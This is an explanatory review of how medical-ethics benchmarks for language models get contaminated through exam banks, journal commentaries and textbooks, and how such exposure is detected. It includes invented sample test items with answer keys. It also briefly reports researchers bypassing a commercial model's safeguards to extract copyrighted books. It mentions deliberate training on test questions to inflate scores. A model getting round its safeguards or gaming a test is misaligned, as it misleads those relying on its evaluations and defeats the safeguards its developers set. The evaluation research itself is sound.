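# Contamination of medical-ethics tests for language models by licensing-exam questions and published ethics cases

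## What counts as contamination in a test of medical ethics?

Before anyone relies on a large language model in a clinic, researchers want to know how it handles medical ethics, including consent, confidentiality, refusal of treatment, and the sharing of scarce care. Many of their test questions come from existing material, such as practice questions for licensing exams, textbooks, and journal articles in which an expert comments on a case. Models are trained on enormous amounts of text, which may include the same material. If so, the model can produce the right answer from recall, and nobody can tell this from the score alone.

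A test is contaminated when a model's training data includes the test questions, or the texts that supply their answers, so that a score may reflect recall. Researchers developed this idea on tests of reading, coding and general knowledge. It is harder to apply to ethics, because the text that supplies an answer is often the same text that teaches the subject.

### Two invented questions

Here is a made-up question in the style of the USMLE, the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

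> A 46-year-old woman comes to the hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. She is alert, and she explains in her own words that she may die without a transfusion. She refuses blood on religious grounds. Her husband, who does not share her faith, asks the physician to transfuse her once she loses consciousness. What should the physician do?
>
> A. Transfuse her once she loses consciousness, with the husband's consent
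>
> B. Ask a court to order the transfusion
>
> C. Respect her refusal and give every other treatment she accepts
>
> D. Postpone treatment until a psychiatrist has examined her

The stem is the story and the question after it. The options are the four possible answers, and the key is the one the question's writer counts as correct, which here is C.

The other common format is an open-ended case. The case below is also invented, as is the short commentary that an ethics journal might print with it.

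> Case: An 81-year-old widower with early dementia has fallen twice at home. He wants to keep living there alone. His daughter holds a power of attorney for his health care, which takes effect if he can no longer decide for himself. She asks his physician to certify that he can't, so that she can move him to a nursing home. What should the physician do? Commentary: The physician has to assess directly whether this man can make this decision, because a diagnosis of dementia doesn't settle it. While he has capacity, his daughter has no authority to decide for him. The physician should ask her what she is afraid of, since a fear of finding him on the floor calls for a different response than exhaustion does. Rails, an alarm and a daily visit may make the home safe enough. The physician should also tell the father about his daughter's request.

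A test maker can turn that commentary into a checklist:

1. Assess his capacity for this particular decision.
2. Recognise that the daughter's authority has not yet begun.
3. Ask the daughter what she fears.
4. Look for ways to make the home safer.
5. Tell the father about the request.

### How an answer becomes a score

Papers in this field often report expert agreement, meaning how often a model's answers match one of three quite different standards: an answer key, an expert panel or a published expert commentary.

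With an answer key, scoring is mechanical. Only C earns a point, and the model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. A model that guesses at random among four options will get about a quarter of them right.

Physicians or ethicists on an expert panel read what the model wrote about the widower and judge, without an answer key, whether it is sound. A panel can give credit for a good point that nobody anticipated, but it is slow and expensive, and its members won't always agree. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Medical Ethics from Knowledge to Practice*, cite one such panel's evaluation of GPT-4.

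Checklist scoring is the cheaper substitute. A grader, usually another language model, marks whether the answer covers each reference point. PrinciplismQA, a test built by Hong and colleagues, gives 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for a missing or wrong point, then averages the scores. Say a model tells the physician to assess the widower's capacity for this decision, notes that the power of attorney isn't in force, never asks what the daughter fears, suggests rails and an alarm, and mentions only in passing that the father should hear about the request. Its score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) / 5, or 0.7. *MedEthicsQA* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) awards a point only where the answer addresses a key point well, so the same answer would probably get three points out of five.

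### How test material gets into a model

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, much of it copied from the web. Post-training then tunes it on chosen examples and feedback so that it answers questions instead of continuing text. Test material can enter at either stage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: scrapers copy a test's files from a public repository, or pick up blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its problems; a post-training set includes questions modelled on the test; or somebody adds the test questions on purpose to raise a score. A model's "knowledge cutoff", the date at which its training text supposedly ends, gives only limited protection. According to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper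 on a physics olympiad, the cutoff usually reflects only the pretraining data. Because pretraining is so expensive, developers often build several releases on one pretrained model, and they may use newer text in post-training. There is therefore some risk of contamination whenever a test came out before the model did.

### Exact items, source cases and general reading

Exact-item exposure means that the test question itself was in the training data, with or without its answer. For the transfusion question, the source could be a flashcard site with a copy of the stem and options. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates input contamination, where only the question appears, from input-and-label contamination, where the answer appears as well. A model trained on both the question and the answer can memorise the link between this stem and option C.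 Training on the question alone may help a little because the wording is familiar, but it doesn't supply the answer. For the widower case, exact-item exposure would mean that the training data included the case as the test maker worded it, possibly with the checklist attached.

Source-case exposure means that the training data included the published case or commentary that a test question is based on. The widower's case comes from a journal article, while the transfusion question, at least as invented here, has no source case. A model may have trained on the article years before anyone used it in a test. Searching the training data for the test's wording could miss the article, since test makers sometimes rewrite the cases they borrow, as Hong and colleagues did for copyright reasons.

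General ethics text teaches the norms without containing the test question or its source case, so it doesn't count as contamination. It includes codes of conduct, textbooks and most articles. For example, a chapter on refusal of treatment explains that an adult with capacity may refuse a life-saving transfusion and that her spouse can't overrule her, and answer C follows from those rules. An article on dementia explains that capacity depends on the decision at hand, which gives a model the first checklist point for the widower's case.

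But the right label for a textbook passage depends on the test. Hong and colleagues had a model write multiple-choice questions directly from textbook passages. Each passage supplies the answer to its question, so exposure to it is more like source-case exposure than general reading. The same passage would be general ethics text for a test whose questions weren't written from it.

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) makes a similar division for language tests of every kind. Guideline contamination is exposure to the instructions that human labellers followed, raw text contamination is exposure to the text before they labelled it, and annotation contamination is exposure to the labels. Norms, source case and key match these fairly well, except that a case in an ethics journal has an expert's answer printed right below it, while raw text in that scheme is text that nobody has yet added an answer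 to, such as a Wikipedia article.

### Why the commentary is in effect the answer key

Older work on contamination treated source texts as fairly harmless. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, considered reading tests whose passages were in the training data but whose questions and answers were not. According to the paper, the model "gains only background information" from such a passage. That is plausible for a reading test, because the model gets the passage during the test anyway.

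In a checklist test, the model gets the case and the question, but only the grader sees the commentary, in the form of a list. Hong and colleagues used language models to extract considerations and recommendations from the published commentary and split them into single sentences. Medical experts then reviewed the lists and revised only 2.8% of the points in the questions they kept. Wei and colleagues started with the answer. Their pipeline broke a paragraph of advice from a medical paper into key points, then wrote a question to fit them.

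Suppose two models are tested on the widower's case. One was trained on the commentary and can reproduce all five points, including the slightly unexpected one about the daughter's fears. The other was not, and it advises the physician to check whether any of the man's medicines make him dizzy and to let him try a month at home with an alarm before deciding. This is good advice, but the point about medicines earns no credit because the commentator didn't mention them. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts as contamination any leak that "provides a signal for the correct label" of a test example, and the commentary clearly does.

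The commentary is still an imperfect answer key, because the model has to connect a rewritten case with an article it may have seen only once in training. Some of the points are also so standard that any model trained on enough ethics text would produce them. Experts reviewed the PrinciplismQA checklists to make sure they expressed consensus and not just one author's opinion. The more they succeeded, the less a model would gain from having trained on the particular commentary, since it could learn the same points from general ethics text. The advantage should be largest on points specific to the commentator.

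### Where learning ends and leakage begins

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) defines contamination as training information that "improperly overlaps" with the test. Most of the disagreement is about which overlap counts as improper.

Medical students study casebooks and question banks, and this isn't considered cheating. Knowing the norms is part of the competence that an ethics test is supposed to measure. No one can work out from logic alone that a husband has no veto over his wife's refusal of a blood transfusion; people have to be taught it. If a developer removed every discussion of refusal from the training data, the model might fail the transfusion question, but that failure wouldn't show how well it reasons.

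Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, defend a good deal of preparation on similar grounds. They agree that test data should never appear in training data, but they consider "training on the test task" acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Developers do this when they use what they know about the kind of task in a test, for example by including many question-and-answer exercises in the training data. The paper compares this to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage and which the organisers allowed for everyone instead of banning.

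In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical version of this view as an objection to their own work. On this view, perhaps developers should include all common tasks in the training data, and then it wouldn't matter much whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones. The objection has some force in medicine, because cases involving refused transfusions and worried daughters recur, and a model that has absorbed thousands of them may be useful for the next one. Spiesberger and colleagues accept the point but reply that people who take this view should state openly that their tests no longer measure performance on unseen problems, and that filling in between familiar examples, even perfectly, may not be the same ability.

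The argument against leniency is that a test score is useful because it indicates how a model will handle untested cases, which a memorised answer can't show. If the woman with the ulcer were replaced by a nine-year-old girl whose parents refuse the blood, most of the story would stay the same, but the accepted answer would change, because parents generally can't refuse a life-saving transfusion on a child's behalf. A model that had only memorised the original answer would get the new question wrong.

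The comparison with students is also weaker than it looks. *Skill-Mix* (2023) points out that exams written for people are hard because they are closed-book and timed, conditions that matter little for a model trained on the textbooks and course materials. It also describes "cramming for the leaderboard", where developers deliberately train on easily generated data that resembles a test. Students cram too, but examining boards keep their live questions secret, so students face new questions on the day, whereas a model tested on a public question bank is examined on the practice questions.

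That seems decisive against exposure to the exact item, at least where the answer key was included. It is less decisive when the training text is less like the test question, and similarity alone doesn't draw the line very well in ethics. Spiesberger and colleagues, who studied coding and reasoning problems, use the term "semantic duplicate" for a training example with different wording but the same logical core, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Their definition also includes training examples that state a broader task or supply the insight needed. In ethics, this would make a textbook sentence about the right to refuse treatment a duplicate of the transfusion question, and ordinary teaching would count as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) has the same difficulty with its category of domain-level contamination, where the training and test questions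 come from roughly the same distribution, such as two random halves of one benchmark. That category would also cover a student who practises on half of a question bank and is tested on the other half.

A better criterion is how widely the training helps. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to describe cases where training on copies of some test items improves results on the rest of that test but not on related tests. Practice with transfusion questions is hard to object to if it also helps a model with feeding tubes, dialysis and the nine-year-old girl. If it helps only with more questions from the same bank, the model has mostly learned the habits of the bank's writers.

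Source cases pose a problem under any of these definitions. Ethics journals publish commentaries for people to learn from, and a developer who removed them all would end up with a model trained on less of the ethics literature. The fault lies with the evaluation, in which someone grades the model against an article from its training data and then reports agreement with experts.

### Reading a rise between model generations

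Suppose that an older model scores 60 on an ethics test and its successor scores 80. Score inflation is the part of a score that would disappear if the model had not been exposed to the test material. Write S for the reported score, C for the score without exposure, and I for the inflation, so that S = C + I. The rise is then

S_new − S_old = (C_new − C_old) + (I_new − I_old).

If exposure adds 10 points to both scores, the whole 20-point rise is real even though both scores are too high. If it adds nothing to the older model's score and 15 points to the newer one's, only 5 points of the rise are real. A badly contaminated test can still give a fair comparison if exposure inflates both models' scores by the same amount.

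Newer models have probably had more exposure. A test published between the releases of two models can only have reached the later model. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of new tests spread quickly through repositories, forums and derivative datasets, and from there into refreshed training data. However, exposure can only add points that a model would otherwise have missed, so a model that already answers most questions correctly has less to gain from it.

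Comparisons between models can mislead even when no test material has leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue, from tests of general knowledge and mathematics, that models differ in how much they have practised the type of task, and they propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. In ethics, a newer model might have learned to write long answers covering many considerations. It would probably score higher on a checklist without judging the widower's case any better. Wei and colleagues average multiple-choice accuracy and checklist score into one "Ethics Score". If that score rises, the cause could be a memorised answer key, a memorised commentary, more practice with either format or better ethical judgment, and nobody can tell which from the average alone.

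## Where do the questions and cases in these tests come from?

Most direct measurements of contamination in medicine use general exam questions, and very few of those are about ethics. While building MedEthicsQA, Wei and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each test question in five medical benchmarks concerned ethics. In MedQA, a widely used set of licensing-exam questions, 20 of 1,265 questions got at least one vote. The medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, had 23 among 1,006, and all five benchmarks together had 187 among 12,500, or 1.5%. Only 131 questions got at least two votes, and 103 got all three, including 15 in MedQA and 14 in MMLU. The count may be a little low, since the search seems to have started from ethics keywords, and a question about a husband who wants his wife transfused may not contain any.

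A model could therefore fail every ethics question in MedQA and lose only 1.6 points. If researchers find that exposure adds five points to a MedQA score, the result is about diagnoses and drug doses, and applying it to ethics requires an assumption. Scoring the ethics questions separately doesn't help much, because there are so few. For a model that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error on a set of 20 is about nine points. Tests made up entirely of ethics questions avoid this problem.

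### Questions taken from exams and question banks

For the multiple-choice half of MedEthicsQA, Wei and colleagues collected 29,000 candidate questions from the five benchmarks and five websites. Three of the sites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, offer study material for medical trainees. The other two, Quizlet and ProProfs, host user-made flashcards and quizzes. The team used the voting models to filter out questions that weren't about ethics, then removed near-duplicates and questions that every small model answered correctly, which left 5,623. They also shuffled the options, so memorising the letter of the right answer wouldn't help a model, although it could still recognise the answer's text. The paper reports no contamination check, and the search for near-duplicates compared the questions only with one another, not with any training data.

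The benchmarks' test questions can account for at most 187 of the 5,623. The rest must come from the websites or from practice questions published alongside the benchmarks, but Wei and colleagues give no count per site. That count would be useful because a scraper can easily copy a flashcard that anyone can open. Whoever made the card may have typed it out from a paid bank, in which case the bank's paywall wouldn't keep the question from being scraped.

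It is a little unclear whether the bank questions can legally be redistributed. Wei and colleagues say they checked the licences and that these allow it. A group at Emory University, in *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (2026), treats its bank questions, including those from AMBOSS, as copyright-protected and doesn't reproduce them. Both could be right if AMBOSS offers some questions on freer terms than others. Either way, Wei and colleagues put MedEthicsQA on GitHub, a public site for code and data, so every question in it is now public.

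The Emory group tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on 200 questions. Eighty came from UWorld and 50 from AMBOSS, which both prepare medical students for Step 2 of the USMLE, and 70 came from Orthobullets, a question bank for orthopaedic residents. UWorld generates its practice tests at random, and 15 questions appeared in both of the group's 40-question sets, so the study has 185 different questions. The group pasted each question into the free chatbots word for word, so a model that had trained on a question would have received it again in the same wording. The group reports no contamination check, though it mentions differences in training data as one possible reason Claude did better.

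Not all 200 are ethics questions like the transfusion case. UWorld's category also covers health policy and patient safety, and one Orthobullets question is about how long patients speak before the physician interrupts them. The answer comes from published research, and Claude correctly cited studies from 1984 and 2019 in its replies. Training on that research helps a model answer such a question even if the question bank was not in its training data. The human scores in the study have a similar weakness, since some users may have been answering questions for the second time, as the Emory group points out. The scores are also averages supplied by the banks, which don't disclose how they calculate them.

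Two other tests also take questions from existing exams. *MedEthicEval* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test of Chinese medical ethics, uses 629 knowledge questions from four public Chinese datasets, one of which is also called MedQA. The language model Qwen2.5 picked out the ethics questions, and medical students checked the selection. Since anyone could download these datasets, models may have been trained on the exact questions. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026), a test of Australian mental-health ethics, copies 63 official sample questions for the National Psychology Examination verbatim. These are less than 5% of the test's 1,377 multiple-choice questions, so memorising all of them couldn't raise a model's total score much.

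### Questions written from books, papers and codes

Writing new questions may not fully prevent contamination. A new question can't be in training data collected before it was written, but test makers usually take the correct answer from a published text, which could be in that data.

Hong and colleagues drew the multiple-choice questions in PrinciplismQA from 350 English-language ethics textbooks published since 2010, 65 of them from Springer. GPT-4o divided the books into about 93,000 passages that looked worth examining. It then wrote about 90,000 four-option questions, taking the wrong options from the same passages where it could. The team used three other models to filter out easy questions, and also removed questions that were ambiguous or conflicted with international standards. They sent about 2,500 questions to a panel of medical experts, who kept 2,182.

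The sample question in their appendix shows how closely a new question can follow its source. A nursing-ethics textbook says that a proxy decision maker must be "appropriate and able to make an informed and uncoerced decision". The question asks how a provider should approach decisions for a patient with diminished autonomy, and the correct option calls for a proxy who is "appropriate and capable of making informed and uncoerced decisions". None of the wrong options uses this language, so a model trained on the book could recognize the answer by its phrasing. It probably wouldn't need to, though, because one wrong option disregards the patient's current circumstances and another leaves out the family, and most people could rule those out without any textbook.

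Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o to draw 5,351 open-ended questions and their reference answers, a page at a time, from about 2,100 ethics papers indexed in PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. They discarded any answer that differed too much in meaning from its source paragraph, because GPT-4o had probably made it up. Human checkers examined 1,200 of the questions, asking among other things whether each answer came from the source text, and rejected only 42. These checks are good quality control, but they also mean that nearly every answer is in a published paper that a model may have trained on.

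Apart from the 63 exam questions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the questions in PsychEthicsBench, using 392 principles from five Australian codes and policy documents. Each question corresponds to one principle. The answers therefore come from these documents, as PrinciplismQA's come from the textbooks, but this is hard to call leakage because Shen and colleagues want to know whether models have learned the Australian rules.

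Sam and Vavekanand (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models*, chose subjects where rules would settle the answers, so they didn't have to get people to agree on each dilemma. One of their tests uses triage training questions for doctors, and a language model wrote the other from medical law. But a rule clear enough to settle a dilemma has probably appeared in print many times.

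A question written by a model may not be entirely new either. The model learned from the same web as other models, so when asked for an exam question on informed consent, it may produce one very close to a question already in a question bank. Human revision should reduce this risk. Jin and colleagues had Qwen2.5 write 236 requests that violate medical ethics and 200 dilemmas, all of which experts reviewed or refined. They chose Qwen2.5 partly because they could run it on their own machines, which they say avoids data leakage. That protects the questions only while the team is writing them, and the finished benchmark is now on GitHub. Qwen2.5 was also one of the six models tested, and it got the best score for recognising violations. This may have nothing to do with contamination, but it isn't ideal to test a model on questions it wrote.

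### Cases from journals

Models are most likely to have seen the source cases for the open-ended part of PrinciplismQA. Hong and colleagues took these cases from the "Case and Commentary" section of the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, which is free online. From everything the section published between January 1999 and June 2025, they selected 702 articles with a clear sequence of case, commentary and discussion, which yielded 1,466 questions on 677 cases. Cases from the early years had been online for two decades before any of the tested models existed.

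The team only "moderately rephrased" the case descriptions, so a model might still recognise a case from its facts. In the paper's sample case, Dr. Avery, an emergency medicine resident, has to decide whether to restrain Scott Daley, who has a head injury, has been drinking and wants to leave. If those names come from the journal, they identify the article and its commentary. The first version of the paper reports no contamination check.

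Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, had six ethicists assess GPT-4's responses to eight vignettes. The abstract doesn't give the source of the vignettes. Balas (2023), in *From Bytes to Bedside*, a short account of the study for a general audience, mentions only "a limited number of ethical dilemmas". If the team wrote the vignettes for the study and kept them private, GPT-4 can't have trained on them. If they came from a casebook, it may have trained on both the cases and an expert's discussion of them. Two familiar vignettes would make up a quarter of the test. The ethicists wouldn't necessarily notice, because advice recalled from a commentary can be as good as advice GPT-4 worked out itself.

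### Dropping the questions that models already get right

Wei and colleagues and Hong and colleagues removed easy questions before publishing their tests, because a question that every model gets right can't help rank them. This filter can't separate obvious questions from ones the models have memorised, so it removes both. That probably makes the test cleaner for the models used for filtering. But later models can still memorise the questions that remain, which can exaggerate the difference between generations.

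Suppose a bank has 1,000 questions. An older model has memorised 100 that it would otherwise get wrong. A newer model has memorised the same 100 and another 50 that appeared online later, all of which it would otherwise get wrong. On the full bank, memorisation adds 10 percentage points to the older model's score and 15 to the newer one's, so it accounts for five points of any improvement from the older model to the newer one. The test maker then drops the 700 questions that the older model gets right, including the 100 it memorised. The 50 that only the newer model memorised are among the 300 that remain, so memorisation now adds almost 17 points to the newer model's score and nothing to the older one's.

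The filter would distort this comparison even if neither model had memorised anything. The older model now scores zero, because the test consists entirely of questions it got wrong. Real filters use several models and are less drastic, but they have the same bias. For example, three models might each get 90% of the questions right, with independent mistakes. If the test maker drops every question that all three get right, about 73% of the test disappears, and each model scores about 63% on the rest. An equally accurate fourth model, whose mistakes are also independent, would still score 90%. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gap would be smaller, but it would still favour any model that wasn't used in the filtering.

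How much this matters depends on the filtering rule. Wei and colleagues dropped a question only if all their small models got it right, so one weak model's wrong answer was enough to keep it in. Those models probably included Llama 2 7B, which still gets only about half of the remaining questions right, so the filter may have been fairly mild. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of the time, and went from about 90,000 questions to about 5,000. Their results rank GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 against models that weren't used for filtering, which is a reason to treat the ranking with some caution.

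Filtering with small models doesn't remove questions that only larger models have memorised, and larger models generally memorise more of their training data. Their higher scores will then look like better ethical knowledge. Wei and colleagues found that scores rose with model size, but their design can't separate memorisation from better ethical knowledge as an explanation.

Filtering out easy questions can also leave a test with a higher share of defective ones. If the answer key is wrong, a good model's correct answer is marked as a mistake, so the question stays in. Wei and colleagues saw a related pattern in their open-ended questions, where the lowest-scoring ones were more often of poor quality. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that has memorised a wrong key gets credit that a better-informed model doesn't. Hong and colleagues had experts review the questions after filtering,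 which should have caught many of the defective ones. Neither team reports how models scored on the questions it dropped, so the size of the distortion is unknown. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by having GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the quality of each other's questions, without dropping any for being easy.

### The tests side by side

In the table, "answer text" means a key, or any published passage that supplies the answer.

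| Test | Source | Public or paywalled | Answer text public? | Reworded? | Contamination check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthicsQA, multiple choice, by Wei and colleagues | Five medical benchmarks and five question websites | Mixed at the source; the finished set is public | Yes for the benchmarks; no breakdown for the websites | No rewording reported; options shuffled | None reported |
| MedEthicsQA, open-ended, by Wei and colleagues | About 2,100 papers in PubMed | Varies by journal; the finished set is public | Yes, in the papers | New questions; answers stay close to the papers | None reported |
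| PrinciplismQA, multiple choice, by Hong and colleagues | 350 textbooks | Mostly commercial books | Yes, in the textbooks | New questions, sometimes with the book's phrasing | None reported in the first version |
| PrinciplismQA, open-ended, by Hong and colleagues | 677 cases from the *AMA Journal of Ethics* | Public | Yes, in the commentaries | Cases moderately rephrased | None reported in the first version |
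| MedEthicEval, knowledge, by Jin and colleagues | Four Chinese exam datasets | Public | Yes | No rewording described | None in the account of its construction |
| MedEthicEval, application, by Jin and colleagues | Items written by Qwen2.5 and revised by experts | Finished set is public | Guidelines and textbooks only | New items | None in the account of its construction |
| PsychEthicsBench, by Shen and colleagues | 63 exam samples; the rest written from 392 principles | Exam samples published; codes public | Yes, in the codes | Exam samples verbatim; the rest new | None in the account of its construction |
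| Eight vignettes, by Balas and colleagues | Not given in the abstract or in Balas's summary | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None mentioned in the abstract or summary |
| 200 questions in *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* | UWorld, AMBOSS and Orthobullets | Copyright-protected banks for subscribers | Officially for subscribers only | No, pasted verbatim | None reported |

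## What shows that this material is in training data?

Nobody appears to have published an audit that searches training data for medical-ethics questions or the cases behind them. The available evidence comes from other medical questions, diagnostic case reports and general tests. Developers of the leading commercial models don't release their training data, so researchers have to search open collections of training text or the live web.

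The table shows how strong the evidence is for each route. "Documented" means that a developer has said it trained on this kind of text, or that researchers have found it in a collection that developers train on. "Likely" means that the text is freely available where developers usually collect training data, but nobody has shown that they collected it. "Unknown" means that the evidence doesn't support a guess either way.

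| Route | Medical or general material | Ethics test material |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases on web pages | Documented for diagnostic cases | Likely |
| Open-access papers in PubMed Central | Documented | Likely |
| Books from pirate libraries | Documented | Unknown for any particular title |
| Exam questions copied to study sites | Documented for general exams, likely for medical ones | Likely |
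| Benchmark files on public repositories | Likely | Likely for the older sets |
| Training splits of medical benchmarks | Documented | Likely, in small numbers |
| Appendices of published studies | Unknown | Unknown |

### Searching a training corpus

The most direct check is to search a collection of training text for a question's exact wording. Scanning terabytes for every question would take far too long, so Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a compressed index that finds any string within seconds. The index covers 46 terabytes of text: the Pile, an open collection from 2020; DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages up to 2022; and three early-2025 crawls by Common Crawl, which archives the public web.

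Their program cuts a question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and looks up every string. It then calculates

η = (strings found at least once) / (all strings).

A question counts as clean if its η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious if it is in between. For dirty questions, a language model checks whether the matching documents also give the answer.

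The stem of the invented question about the woman with the bleeding ulcer yields 52 strings, the first of which is "A 46-year-old woman comes to the hospital with a b". If the corpus contains a flashcard with an exact copy of the stem, all 52 strings match. If the card has "doctor" instead of "physician" both times, 13 of the strings no longer match. η then drops to 75% and the question is only suspicious, even though a model trained on the card has seen nearly the whole question.

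Xu and colleagues ran the check on 24 tests, none of which was an ethics test. The closest was MMLU, which includes some medicine. In a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, 27.7% were dirty in DCLM-baseline, 13.2% in the Pile and 13.5% in the January 2025 crawl. Across all the tests, 83% of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with the answer, in the same form as in the test. Another 11% appeared without the answer, and about 1% were false matches, usually because the question was very short.

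A search hit means that the text was in the corpus. If a model's developer trained it on that corpus, the model was exposed to the text, though it may not have memorized it. For a closed model, a hit shows only that the text was available to collect.

A search that finds no match proves much less than one that does, because the copy may be worded slightly differently, be in another collection, or be in post-training data, which a search of a pretraining corpus doesn't cover. Reworded cases, such as those in PrinciplismQA, are especially easy to miss. It would be better to search for details that survived the rewording, such as "Dr. Avery" and "Scott Daley" in the same document. Xu and colleagues' index is slow at finding two phrases together, but they say that its predecessor, infini-gram, does this efficiently.

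Developers can search their own training data, which outsiders can't. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), the paper on Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, describes a search for medical multiple-choice questions. A question counted as overlapping if all of it, or at least 512 consecutive characters, appeared in a training document. The search ignored the answer options because copies often order or format them differently. The paper calls this method conservative, which is true in one respect, since a question counts even if its answer is missing. But the rule is rather lenient with questions shorter than 512 characters, because they have to match completely. The stem of the ulcer question is 339 characters long, so the flashcard with "doctor" in it wouldn't count.

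*MedLLM* (2026) describes a small open medical model whose training data is harder to check for contamination, because the developers chose web text for its resemblance to MedQA and two other medical benchmarks. They found no exact matches with the benchmarks. A search for shared runs of 20 words flagged 22 passages, but on inspection all were stock biomedical phrases. The developers concede that text can supply an answer without copying the question. They argue that this didn't happen, because the model scored very low on MedQA and MedMCQA, a large set of Indian medical entrance-exam questions. That argument is sensible for this model but less reassuring about larger ones, since a model with under a billion parameters may be too small to retain its training text.

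An audit of ethics questions wouldn't be difficult, because Xu and colleagues let anyone upload a test to check against their corpora, and MedEthicsQA is a public file. The results would be most useful for questions taken from exam banks, because their wording is probably close to the original.

### Journal cases and open-access papers

The best parallel to models' exposure to published source cases comes from research on diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) tested a medical model on case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The developers had kept these reports out of the medical text used for fine-tuning, but they suspected that the pretraining data contained some of them, either from the journal or from sites that reproduced them. They searched for runs of 512 characters that appeared in both a report and the pretraining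 data, and found at least one for 51 of 302 reports (16.9%), all from before 2022.

The model did about equally well on the older and the newer reports, but this comparison is too weak to show that the exposure didn't inflate its scores. Only about a fifth of the older reports had any overlap, so even if training on a report added 20 points to the model's accuracy on it, the average for the older group would rise by only about four. With 65 newer reports to compare against, a four-point difference would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. Some of the reports without a match may also have been in the data in a shorter or reworded form.

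This makes exposure to the *AMA Journal of Ethics* cases seem very likely, since that journal is free to read, while much of the *New England Journal* is only for subscribers. Other sites have also had plenty of time to copy or quote the older cases. Exposure is less likely for cases from 2025, because many models had finished pretraining by then. The evidence comes from diagnostic cases, however, so it shows only that exposure to the ethics cases is likely.

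For research papers, the main open source is PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles. The Pile includes a large part of it. Developers of models that handle images also use it. According to *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), practically every open training mix with biomedical content includes PMC-OA, a collection of images from the archive. Ethics papers have few images, so the text collections matter more here.

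Models may not have trained on all of the roughly 2,100 papers behind the open-ended half of MedEthicsQA. Wei and colleagues found those papers through PubMed, which indexes paywalled articles as well as free ones. A scraper may get only the abstract of a paywalled paper, and the paragraph of advice that became the reference answer is probably later in the paper.

### Books

There is good evidence that developers have trained models on pirated books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) studied Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that was in the training data of several models. Books3 has been a focus of copyright litigation, and Cooper and colleagues note that the first two US decisions found that training a model can be fair use, with significant limits. The legality of the copying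 doesn't affect test scores, but the lawsuits have drawn attention to what is in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues wanted to know how much of a particular book a particular model had memorised. They took 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. For each book, they moved through the text in steps of 10 characters, each time taking a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. If z₁ to z₁₀₀ are the tokens of the passage, the probability is

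p = Pr(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × Pr(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × Pr(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉).

Because p is the product of 50 token probabilities, it is tiny unless the model assigns every token a probability close to 100%. At 90% per token, p is only about 0.5%. The study counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token, and a model hardly ever reaches that on text it hasn't memorised.

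Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised a few almost completely. These included *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, which it could reproduce nearly word for word from the opening few words. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. After they bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it produced some entire books almost verbatim, with a recall score of 95.8% in one case.

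Cooper and colleagues single out only famous novels as examples. A collection of nearly 200,000 books probably includes some on medical ethics, but confirming this would require checking its titles against the casebooks and textbooks that test makers use. How well a model remembers famous novels is also a poor guide to how well it remembers a casebook, because people quote famous novels all over the web and rarely quote casebooks.

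A model might have learned from an ethics casebook even if an attempt to extract the text fails. Extraction requires nearly exact wording, but an answer graded with a checklist can earn credit for making a point in any words. A model could be unable to reproduce any sentence of a commentary and still give its advice, such as asking the daughter what she fears.

### Question banks and the open web

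Questions from commercial question banks often end up on free websites. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tests for this automatically by searching Google for each question together with its correct answer. GPT-5 then checks the results for an exact or near-exact copy of the question. A page that only teaches the relevant fact doesn't count.

To test the program, people searched for 229 questions by hand on four search engines. The program's results matched theirs for 71% of the questions. When it marked a question as online, it was right 86% of the time, but its overall scores imply that it missed more than 40% of the questions people found. Its counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

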